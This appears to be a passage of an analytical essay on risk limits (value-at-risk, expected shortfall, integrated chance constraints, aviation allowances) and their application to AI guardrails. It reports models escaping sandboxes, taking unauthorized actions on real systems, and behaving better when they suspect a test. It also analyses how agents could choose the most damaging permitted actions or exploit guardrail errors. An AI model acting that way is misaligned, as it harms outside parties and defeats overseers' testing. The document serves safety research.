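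In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option pricing, state prices have no upper limit as long as stocks are expected to earn more or less than bonds. But they can rise very slowly. In Basak and Shapiro's example, the average price reaches 100 only if the losing states have a combined probability below one in 10³⁰. The theorem holds in this market, but a trader who wanted $100 in the other states would have to promise to pay more than $10³⁰ in the losing ones, so nobody could carry out the trade.

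Real option markets may offer much easier opportunities, because extreme price movements are more common than the model assumes. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, looked for such opportunities in the prices of S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014. They included the gap between buying and selling prices and did not assume a complete market. For each day, they estimated the smallest expected-shortfall level at which a trader could hold a portfolio that cost nothing, passed the limit and might make money.

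The estimates ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39% under a standard model in which volatile days cluster. They were below 0.01% on every day under another model, fitted to the option prices. A limit at the 1% level would therefore have failed on all five days under both models.

The exact levels are uncertain. Two simulations for the same day, using the same model, gave different results, one below 0.01% and the other 0.19%. Armstrong and Brigo don't present the model fitted to option prices as realistic, and they assume the trader can buy any quantity at the quoted price. In a market where all returns are normally distributed, they find that a 1% limit fails only if investors can earn at least 2.665 units of extra return per unit of volatility, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

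### When wealth cannot fall below zero

*On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) studies a company with debts whose managers care only about what is left for the owners after the creditors have been paid. If the company's wealth is less than its debt, the owners get nothing, however large the shortfall. Without a limit on risk, the company therefore gives up all its wealth in the worst states to leave the owners more in good ones.

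The trick in Armstrong and Brigo's proof doesn't work here, because a company that takes losses in a smaller set of states can't make up for it by losing more in each of them. It therefore raises less money.

In one of the paper's examples, the company starts with 100 and owes 100 after a year. A regulator requires that its wealth fall below 90 with probability at most 0.5%. The paper's formulas give these outcomes:

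| | No limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that creditors receive everything | 51% | 63% |
| Probability that creditors receive 90 | 0% | 36% |
| Probability that creditors receive nothing | 49% | 0.5% |
| Average payment to creditors | 51 | 96 |

The limit greatly helps the creditors, but it does nothing for them in the states where the company still collapses, because wealth there is zero, as before.

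An expected-loss limit of the kind Basak and Shapiro proposed, set at 0.87% of initial wealth, leads to the same strategy as the probability limit. Both limits reduce the probability of collapse to 0.5% and leave nothing in a collapse. The managers have no reason to keep 30 or 60 in a failing state, since all of it would go to the creditors. Every failure below the regulator's threshold is therefore total, and a limit on the expected loss can only restrict which states fail. For Basak and Shapiro's risk-averse investor, by contrast, the expected-loss limit made failures milder.

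The two limits stop being equivalent if the regulator protects a high enough level of wealth, which in this example is above 200, twice the debt. Chen and colleagues consider such strict regulation unlikely in practice. Even then, neither limit completely prevents the company from risking total collapse.

### Positive homogeneity

In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and Brigo trace the failure of expected shortfall to a property called positive homogeneity. A risk measure ρ has this property if multiplying a portfolio by a positive number λ multiplies its measured risk by the same number:

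ρ(λX) = λρ(X)

Doubling a position doubles its measured risk, which seems reasonable. But it also means that if a portfolio's measured risk is zero or negative, so is that of a million copies, and if the portfolio is free, so are the copies. A trader who finds a free portfolio with zero or negative measured risk and some chance of a gain can therefore hold it at any size. Armstrong and Brigo prove that under a limit of this kind, the worst-case trader, who values gains in proportion to their size and ignores losses, can reach any utility if and only if such a portfolio exists. In a complete market, one exists for expected shortfall at level p exactly when some states have a price of at least 1/p. A limit at a fixed level can therefore fail even if state prices are bounded.

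So whether the limit works depends on market prices, which risk managers usually don't consult when setting it. Herdegen and Khan (2022) conclude in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* that regulators can rule the problem out in advance with a positively homogeneous measure only if it is as strict as judging each portfolio by its worst possible outcome.

*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) proposes a test for risk measures: if a position can lose money, a large enough multiple of it should be unacceptable. Value-at-risk fails the test because it ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, and a limit on the probability of harm fails for the same reason. Expected shortfall fails because gains can offset losses within the fraction of outcomes it averages over, as the gains of 100 did in the worked case, but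 it passes for positions that can never make a gain.

Positive homogeneity is politically attractive because it appears to treat large and small institutions alike. Armstrong and Brigo reply that a larger institution should be able to manage risk better, and that regulators should therefore hold it to stricter limits.

### Limits set by a concave utility

Their alternative is to penalize losses by an amount that grows faster than the loss. The risk manager ignores gains, gives each loss x a penalty of |x|^γ, with γ greater than 1, and limits the average penalty. This is a limit on expected utility for a concave utility function, in which each additional unit of loss reduces utility by more than the one before.

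Suppose the penalty in the worked case is the cube of the loss, and its average can't exceed one million. The first payoff breaks this limit because its average penalty is 0.0001 × 9,900³, or about 97 million. Shrinking the losing fraction to one in a million raises the average penalty to about a trillion. Under this limit, the agent can raise no more than about 126 by promising to bear losses, and its expected utility can't exceed 13, whereas there was no ceiling under the expected-shortfall limit.

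How fast the penalty must grow depends on the market. Armstrong and Brigo's condition for a complete market is that the average of q^(γ/(γ−1)) over all states be finite. For the prices in the worked case, this requires γ to be greater than 2, so even a squared penalty (γ = 2) wouldn't give a firm ceiling. In the Black–Scholes model, any γ above 1 is enough. Their 2020 paper proves a similar result for incomplete markets with a finite number of assets and equal buying and selling prices. In those markets, a limit of this kind fails only if the market offers a free chance of gain with no risk of loss.

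The first payoff in the worked case earns 99 on average, so someone who cared only about averages would not object to it. The argument for a concave limit depends on the view that one loss of a million is worse than 100 losses of 10,000. A bank's creditors would usually agree, because the bank might survive the smaller losses.

### Limits enforced throughout trading

The other remedy is a limit that the risk manager re-evaluates continually over a short window, which can cap the trader's position. Armstrong and colleagues apply it to traders with S-shaped utility who can buy only a stock and a safe bond. To produce a payoff that drops from 100 to −9,900 at some cutoff in the stock price, the trader may need an enormous position in the stock if the price is close to the cutoff shortly before the final date. The cap rules that position out, so the trader can't guarantee the payoff.

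The remedy works only if the stock's extra return per unit of volatility is below a threshold. For value-at-risk, the threshold is about 2.33/√Δ at the 1% level with interest rates near zero, where Δ is the length of the window in years. For a window of ten trading days it is 11.6, far above the ratio of 0.4 in Basak and Shapiro's example. The size of the permitted loss doesn't affect the threshold, but it determines how large a position the trader can take.

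A trader under an effective limit still wants to gamble. In the simulations, traders who had lost money took the largest position allowed. The researchers calculated that once the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would have been better off if the trader had done nothing.

The remedy fails again if the trader can buy derivatives. The trader can then buy a contract that has the two-level payoff and passes a check of its current probability distribution. If the market moves so that the limit is about to bind, the trader exchanges the contract for a new one with a rarer and larger loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can keep the number of exchanges finite. They suggest applying a concave-utility limit at every moment instead.

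### AI objectives with the same indifference

An AI system is indifferent to severity if its objective gives the same score to failures of very different sizes. Researchers design some training rewards this way because extreme values can make learning unstable. *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long texts, includes a variant whose contextual reward can't fall below −1. The change raised the model's overall test score slightly, from 36.23 to 36.98. *DCPO* (2025) gives a reward of −1 to any answer in the wrong format. If the format is right, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. With this reward, a slightly wrong dose and a fatal one would both score 0 on a medical question.

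The indifference can also come from the training algorithm. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves that the training signal for each token (a word or piece of a word) has a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Under such a bound, lowering the reward for a disaster from −100 to −1,000,000 can't push the signal past the same limit.

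Capping losses can even reward an agent for causing damage. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward function that caps each large loss at −0.3 but rewards the recovery in several smaller steps. An agent that breaks something, repairs it and checks it again can gain 0.3 overall, although it has only restored the original state. The cap affected between 0.4% and 5.2% of turns in the paper's data.

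Ending an episode on failure has a similar effect. If an agent expects to earn another 20 points, it loses those 20 points in any failure that ends the episode, whether it scratches a wall or burns down the building. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyzes agents with a limited budget, for which a loss larger than the remaining budget counts only as the loss of that budget, apart from the value of surviving to act again. An agent with a valuable future therefore has a reason to avoid failure, but not to make an unavoidable failure less severe.

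Armstrong and Brigo's theorem doesn't automatically apply to these systems. It requires scenarios in which the gain from accepting a given expected loss rises without limit as the scenarios become rarer. A coding agent that can earn at most one point for finishing a task has no such scenarios. The theorem also requires an agent that can control its losses in each scenario separately. Chen and colleagues' result fits better because it requires only that losses beyond some point not affect the objective and that the agent gain something by going past that point. But the company they study can lose only the wealth it has, whereas an AI system may do harm far beyond the point at which its score stops falling.

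Designers can make the score depend on severity. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes self-driving systems that receive a fixed penalty for any collision, and others whose penalty grows with the damage or with the car's speed at impact. The penalty must also be large enough to deter unsafe driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated how often a car could crash before each of several published reward functions would favor leaving it parked. Even the most cautious one favored driving over staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

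## AI systems that choose which harms occur

A designer who makes the penalty for a crash grow with the car's speed has foreseen the crash, but an AI agent that works for days with a company's email, code and money can cause harms that nobody listed in advance. The agent also has some control over which harms occur, since it picks its own actions and can often tell what kind of situation it is in. It might favor some harms because they bring high reward, serve its own aims, or occur where nobody tests.

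### Three grounds of selection

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for each task it finishes, and an unsafe shortcut saves little time on most tasks but is the only way to finish a few hard ones. Training will tend to strengthen the shortcut on the hard tasks, so the agent's failures will be concentrated on those tasks, in line with the cutoff rule. The agent has to recognize which tasks are hard, but it doesn't need a plan or any knowledge of how much damage the shortcut does.

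Harms that serve a system's own aims require more ability. The usual examples are gaining resources and escaping correction, because both help with almost any goal. The system must have a goal beyond its current task, judge which actions would advance it, and usually carry out a plan over many steps. These harms are likely to be among the worst, because the people who would normally limit the damage, for example by shutting the system down, can no longer do so. If a bound covers the whole deployment, an escape and everything that follows from it count as one harm event in P(H).

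Harms can also be concentrated in situations that nobody tests. A system that causes this on purpose must tell tests from ordinary use and judge that misbehaving in a test would be to its disadvantage. But it can also happen unintentionally, because developers fix the failures that their tests reveal and leave the rest. Either way, the failure rate is lower in tests than in use, so the evidence for the bound is misleading.

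| Ground of selection | What the system must recognize | Must it judge the stakes? | Must it plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Situations where unsafe actions pay | No | No |
| The system's own aims | Chances to gain resources or avoid correction | Yes, for its own aims | Usually |
| Lack of testing | Whether a situation is a test | Only if it does so on purpose | Only if it does so on purpose |

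### The 2024 guardrail

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes current safety tests as spot checks. A dangerous system may pass them because real use differs from the tests, or because it recognizes a test and temporarily behaves well. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 instead checks each action in context when the agent proposes it.

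The guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Using the highest estimate from any member would be safe, but then the member with the least plausible theory could block everything. The guardrail therefore takes account of each theory's posterior probability, its probability given the data so far.

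Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by posterior probability, is about 2.1%. One version of the guardrail multiplies the two numbers in each row, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound. Here it picks theory 3, so the bound is 30%. Bengio and colleagues prove that once there is enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the data are independent samples from an unchanging source and that the true theory is among those considered.

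Another version does not require independent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. With α = 0.1, it keeps theories 1 and 2, and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three, and the bound is 30%. A guardrail that rejects any action with a bound above C = 5% would therefore allow this action with α = 0.1 but reject it with α = 0.04.

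A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. If each theory starts with a probability of one third, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 88% for α = 0.04 and at least 70% for α = 0.1.

The guardrail can also partly protect against an agent that tampers with the records of harm. The theory "harm has occurred" and the theory "the records show harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

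None of these calculations includes the size of the harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard learning problem named after slot machines. The agent chooses one of ten actions on each of up to 25 turns. Each action has a random set of features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. Each turn's reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent gradually learns the list and favors actions that it expects to give high rewards. If the reward on any turn exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

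Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail given the true theory almost eliminated deaths when C was small, but at C = 0.1 the agent often died. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward until early deaths cut too many episodes short.

In this experiment, the researchers define death as a reward above the set level, which they say imitates a conflict between a user's profits and safety. The link between lucrative actions and danger is therefore an assumption of the experiment, so the results can't be evidence for it. The experiment also treats every explosion as equally bad.

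In this setup, an optimizer would choose the riskiest action the guardrail allows, because that action is always the most rewarding one allowed. At C = 1%, a guardrail that used the true averages would allow only actions whose average reward is at least 2.33 below the explosion level. At C = 10%, it would allow those at least 1.28 below.

The researchers also compared the bound with the true probability of harm. Overall, the bound was too low less often than the theory allowed. But a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, and its low overall rate of underestimation came from the less dangerous actions.

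### The most consequential action that passes

Because the limit applies to each action in its context, an agent behind an accurate guardrail can't copy the power-grid controller and let harm happen for certain in a few scenarios. It can still choose among the actions that pass:

choose the action a with the highest reward, subject to bound(a) ≤ C

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers, and C is 1%. For simplicity, let the guardrail's estimates be exact.

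| Proposed action | Gain to the agent's objective | Probability of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try an update on a spare laptop | 2 | 3% | $100 | $3 | Blocked |
| Restart one server | 1 | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 | Passes |
| Move the customer database | 20 | 0.8% | $500,000 | $4,000 | Passes |
| Replace the whole company's login system | 100 | 0.9% | $50 million | $450,000 | Passes |

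The guardrail blocks an action with an expected loss of $3 and permits one with an expected loss of $450,000. The agent proposes replacing the login system because that gains the most, and it would do so even if the possible loss were ten times larger. This tendency is dangerous if actions that gain more also put more at risk, as they often will, since an ambitious project changes more things, for better or worse. An agent that wanted control for its own purposes would have another reason to prefer such projects.

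Risk estimates contain errors, and an agent that compares many actions will tend to choose ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The guardrail blocks good actions whose risk it overestimates and leaves the agent free to choose bad ones whose risk it underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of making sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

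### A limit on the rise in log-odds

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio and colleagues in 2026, changes both the AI and the rule. The AI is a predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. Its guardrail compares the probability of a fixed harmful event H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds:

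rise = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A negative difference counts as zero. The system releases the answer only if the rise is below a threshold, written a. The rule compares two cases, so it makes the AI responsible only for the risk the AI adds.

A limit on log-odds is a limit on proportional change. With a = 0.1, an answer can multiply the odds of H by at most about 1.105, which permits very different increases in probability:

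| Probability of H if the system withholds the answer | Highest permitted probability | Permitted increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.105 in a million | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 20% | 21.6% | 1.6 percentage points |

The rule is therefore strict about events that are otherwise very unlikely, which is appropriate for catastrophes. But it allows far more added risk in a crisis, when H is already likely. A system that could choose when to contribute to harm would face the loosest limit during a crisis.

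The paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, to keep the log-odds finite. If the floor were one in a million, an answer that raised the probability of H from one in a billion to one in a million would count as no increase.

Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add just under 0.1 to the log-odds and the effects add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, which takes a probability of one in a million to about 2%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit, A, on the rise over a whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed A. Bengio and colleagues warn that checking each answer doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays within A, so designers must check or assume this separately. They suggest dividing a total budget among the answers, but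 leave the details to future work.

The designers choose H, so they can define it to cover harms that would serve an AI's own aims. One of the paper's examples is the system meaningfully reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is a concentration of resources in one actor beyond a set threshold. Each is still a yes-or-no event, so the first example could include both losing the ability to inspect a system for an afternoon and losing control of it forever.

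The paper's main defense against deliberate selection is to avoid giving the predictor any aims. Training may reward accurate predictions about the future, but never the effects of releasing them. The central theorem then bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

When possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 wrong judgments to cause severe harm to 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make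 them all.

That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Without independence, one mistaken belief, such as that slow emotional harm isn't serious, could cause all 10,000 errors together, and the fraction might then be closer to 1%. The argument also offers little reassurance about harms that take only one or two wrong judgments. Neither factor in the theorem can be computed in practice.

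The theorem covers the predictor but not an agent that uses it. If a separate agent proposes actions and the predictor only checks them, the agent can still pick the most consequential action that passes. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

### What sampled tests can show

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can use the Clopper–Pearson formula to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 0.1%.

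Passing 3,000 random tests doesn't show where a system would fail. One system might fail at random on 0.05% of tasks, while another might fail on every task where it has access to payments and no supervisor is present, and on no others. If those tasks also make up 0.05% of the total, each system has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the tests never include payments, the second system is certain to pass.

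Even in an enormous sample, the average failure rate can be a poor guide to the risk in a particular setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The rate was about one incident per 120 million transcripts in the larger search and one per 47,000 in the smaller scan, which covered transcripts where Anthropic had reason to think the model could reach the internet. All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner, after a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. The average over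 481 million transcripts would have greatly understated the risk in those evaluations.

Sampling also can't measure extremely rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no failures, whether the true figure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters at scale because a failure with a probability of one in a billion has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion uses.

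The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate such risks without having to find an input that triggers the failure. Its essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a system that behaves catastrophically only if 20 internal features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for sampling to detect. One method approximates the activity in each layer of the network with a normal distribution, working layer by layer to the output.

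The estimates might not have to be precise. The essay argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign system to take by accident, whereas a system that only pretends to be benign would sometimes misjudge whether it was in training. The pretending system's probability of catastrophe would be small, but far higher than a benign system's. This approach could also reveal something about which cases fail, because it looks for the internal conditions that produce a failure.

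In the center's experiments so far, the new methods have done no better than importance sampling, an established technique that draws rare cases more often and corrects for doing so. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. It targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but the event it studies is the model's choice of a single word or word fragment, which is much simpler than a catastrophe.

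### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

How much these limits matter depends on how much harm a few decisions can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. He uses the idea to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making a system robust. A service that translates restaurant menus is close to low-stakes. Its developers can monitor its errors and retrain it before the errors add up to much harm, so they mostly need to know the average failure rate.

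In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do damage that can't be repaired later, so a low average rate of harm is less reassuring. A customer-service agent that writes thousands of harmless replies is in a high-stakes setting if it is also allowed to erase the customer database. The word "any" in Christiano's definition already allows for selection, because the condition must hold for the worst few decisions the system could make, rather than for a typical few.

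### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic tests whether its models leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did.

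The scenarios are designed to tempt models, so the share of cases in which models reached outside their limits isn't a rate for ordinary use. The share also doesn't measure how much damage the models could have done. Because the tempting item helps with the assigned task, the test mostly covers harms that come with high reward. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests.

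In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

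This suggests that Mythos 5 could judge the stakes but that its judgment had little influence on what it did. An AI that chose severe harms would have to base its actions on the stakes. Mythos 5 behaved more like the traders who don't care how large a loss is.

In October, Anthropic reported unintended model actions that it judged significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents, with minimal real-world impact. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind an access restriction, and getting around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Defining a harm event as "an unintended action on an outside system" would count the mild and severe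 cases alike. The harms may have been mild because of what the models had access to, so they aren't evidence that the models avoid severe harm.

There is less evidence on harms that serve a system's own aims. Anthropic has published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. The studies were meant to give concrete examples of abstract threats, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

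A system can limit its misbehavior to untested runs only if it can suspect tests, and recent models do suspect them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 95% of tests. It would fail only 0.05% of tests. A tester who ran 3,000 tests would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, a tenth of the rate in ordinary runs.

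Anthropic's finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. As cheema objects, the company hardly estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. The added sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Still, if a model behaves better when it expects a test, its failures will be concentrated outside tests, whether or not the model intends it. Monitoring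 in ordinary use might catch what the tests miss, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Whether present systems plan their failures

A skeptic can fairly reply that none of this looks like a strategy. A configuration error, not a decision by the models, determined where the four cybersecurity incidents occurred. In the AISI incident, the model was pursuing its assigned task and reasoned badly about its targets. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Explaining the rules would probably have less effect on a system determined to escape.

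This reply is strong against the claim that present systems choose harms to serve long-term aims, but weaker against selection by reward, which needs no planning. The simulated delivery robot that stayed near its starting point had no strategy, yet its failures occurred where failing saved the most effort. No published 2026 figure establishes how strong this effect is in AI agents. To measure it, a developer would have to record the available reward and possible loss in each scenario and check whether failures cluster where both are high.

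### Refusing to deploy a system that selects

Another objection is that the question is misplaced, because nobody should deploy an AI that chooses its harms, however small δ is. That seems right for a system known to seek out severe harms. But a test of P(H) alone can't identify such a system, since it may fail no more often than a harmless one. A system can also select its failures by reward without being malicious, and a ban on every optimizer that fails where failure increases its reward would cover many ordinary controllers and call centers.

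Developers also have to decide whether to release a model while they are uncertain about its risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic released the models with that rating.

A small remaining doubt can dominate the expected loss. Suppose harm occurs with probability 1%, and a typical failure costs 10. If the system selects its harms, each failure costs a million. A developer who is 99.9% sure that it doesn't select faces an expected loss of

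0.01 × (0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10.1

About 99% of the expected loss comes from the one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. The developer would need to put that chance below about one in 100,000 for ordinary failures to account for most of the loss.

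## Rules that limit the severity of permitted failures

A developer who can't tell whether a system selects which harms it causes can still limit how much damage the permitted failures do. Several rules do this by including severity in the limit. They don't require knowing which scenarios will fail, but each leaves an optimizer some way to cause large losses.

### A cap on the average loss per failure

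The most direct addition to P(H) ≤ δ is a cap on the mean loss when harm occurs:

E[L | H] ≤ m

If a system meets both limits, its expected loss from harm is at most δ · m. But the cap on the mean can reward extra failures. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.1%, each failure costs 1,000, and the cap is 101. The system breaks the cap, since its average failure costs 1,000. The developer then lets it fail in another 0.9% of cases, at a cost of 1 each. The average becomes

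(0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = 100.9

The system now meets both the cap and a 1% limit on the probability of harm. All the severe failures remain, and the expected loss has risen from 1 to 1.009.

By the same arithmetic, an engineer who fixes the small failures raises the average back to 1,000 and puts the system over the cap. A developer could also lower the average without changing the system, by counting trivial mishaps such as a misspelled email as harm. In the power-grid example, a blackout has a severity of 2 on a busy afternoon and 10,000 in a regional emergency. Under a cap of 100, the controller can cause one emergency blackout if it also causes about 101 afternoon blackouts. A limit on P(H) restricts how many afternoon blackouts the controller can add, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add them.

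### A limit on expected excess loss

Dilution works because the conditional mean divides the total loss by the probability of harm. An integrated chance constraint leaves out the division:

E[(L − c)₊] ≤ ε

Here c is a tolerated loss, and (L − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk, in *Integrated chance constraints*, describe such rules as quantitative alternatives to ordinary chance constraints. The expected excess equals the integral of P(L > t) over every level t above c, which is why the constraints are called integrated. With c = 0, the system above has an expected excess of 1 before the developer adds the small failures and 1.009 afterwards, so adding failures never helps it comply.

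The limit also changes which failures an optimizer prefers. Under a bound on P(H), the optimizer fails wherever the gain exceeds a cutoff λ. Under an expected-loss limit with c = 0, it fails wherever

g(s) / L(s) > λ

so it looks for the largest gain per unit of loss. On the power grid, this ratio is 0.5 on a busy afternoon, 0.25 in a heat wave, 0.04 in a gas shortage and 0.005 in a regional emergency. That is the reverse of the ranking under the probability bound. Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit has the same form, except that it weights each loss by its state price.

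Expected-excess limits are also easier to optimize under. Suppose clinic A needs ten doses of a drug on half of all days, clinic B needs ten on the other half, and a rule permits a shortage on at most half of all days. Stocking ten doses at either clinic and none at the other meets the rule. The plan halfway between these two, with five doses at each clinic, breaks the rule because it causes a shortage every day. Gaps like this make the best plan under a chance constraint hard to find. The expected shortage is five doses under all three plans. In linear problems like this one, the plans that meet an integrated chance constraint form a convex set, meaning that any plan between two acceptable plans is also acceptable. For a finite list of scenarios, Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk describe this set with linear inequalities, which they use in an efficient algorithm.

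Pension planners have adopted the method. *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints* (Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk, 2009) uses it as a short-term risk limit for Dutch funds, in response to new guidelines from the regulator. Toukourou and Dufresne (2015) limit the expected amount by which the ratio of a fund's assets to its liabilities falls below a target at the end of each period. They call that amount the "expected shortfall", but it is an average over all outcomes, not only the worst fraction.

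The rule's weakness is that it trades the size of a loss against its probability at a fixed rate. With c = 0 and ε = 0.01, it permits a loss of 1 with probability 1%, but also a loss of a million with probability one in 100 million. An optimizer whose objective doesn't penalize larger losses can exploit this much as it exploits expected shortfall.

The two rules are closely related, because

ES_δ(L) = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)₊] / δ }

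A cap on expected shortfall therefore works like an expected-excess limit whose threshold moves to wherever the worst fraction δ begins. Adding small failures doesn't lower expected shortfall. In the example above, it raises expected shortfall at the 1% level from 100 to 100.9, because the formula always divides by 1% rather than by the probability of harm. But the cap doesn't count failures outside the worst 1%, and gains inside the worst 1% can offset losses there. An integrated chance constraint counts every loss above c and excludes gains.

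### Graded allowances in aviation

Another approach is to set a lower permitted probability for each higher level of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for the systems on large passenger aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, sorts failure conditions into classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, about |
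|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The regulation itself uses words, such as "extremely improbable" for catastrophic conditions, and the FAA offers the numbers as guidelines.

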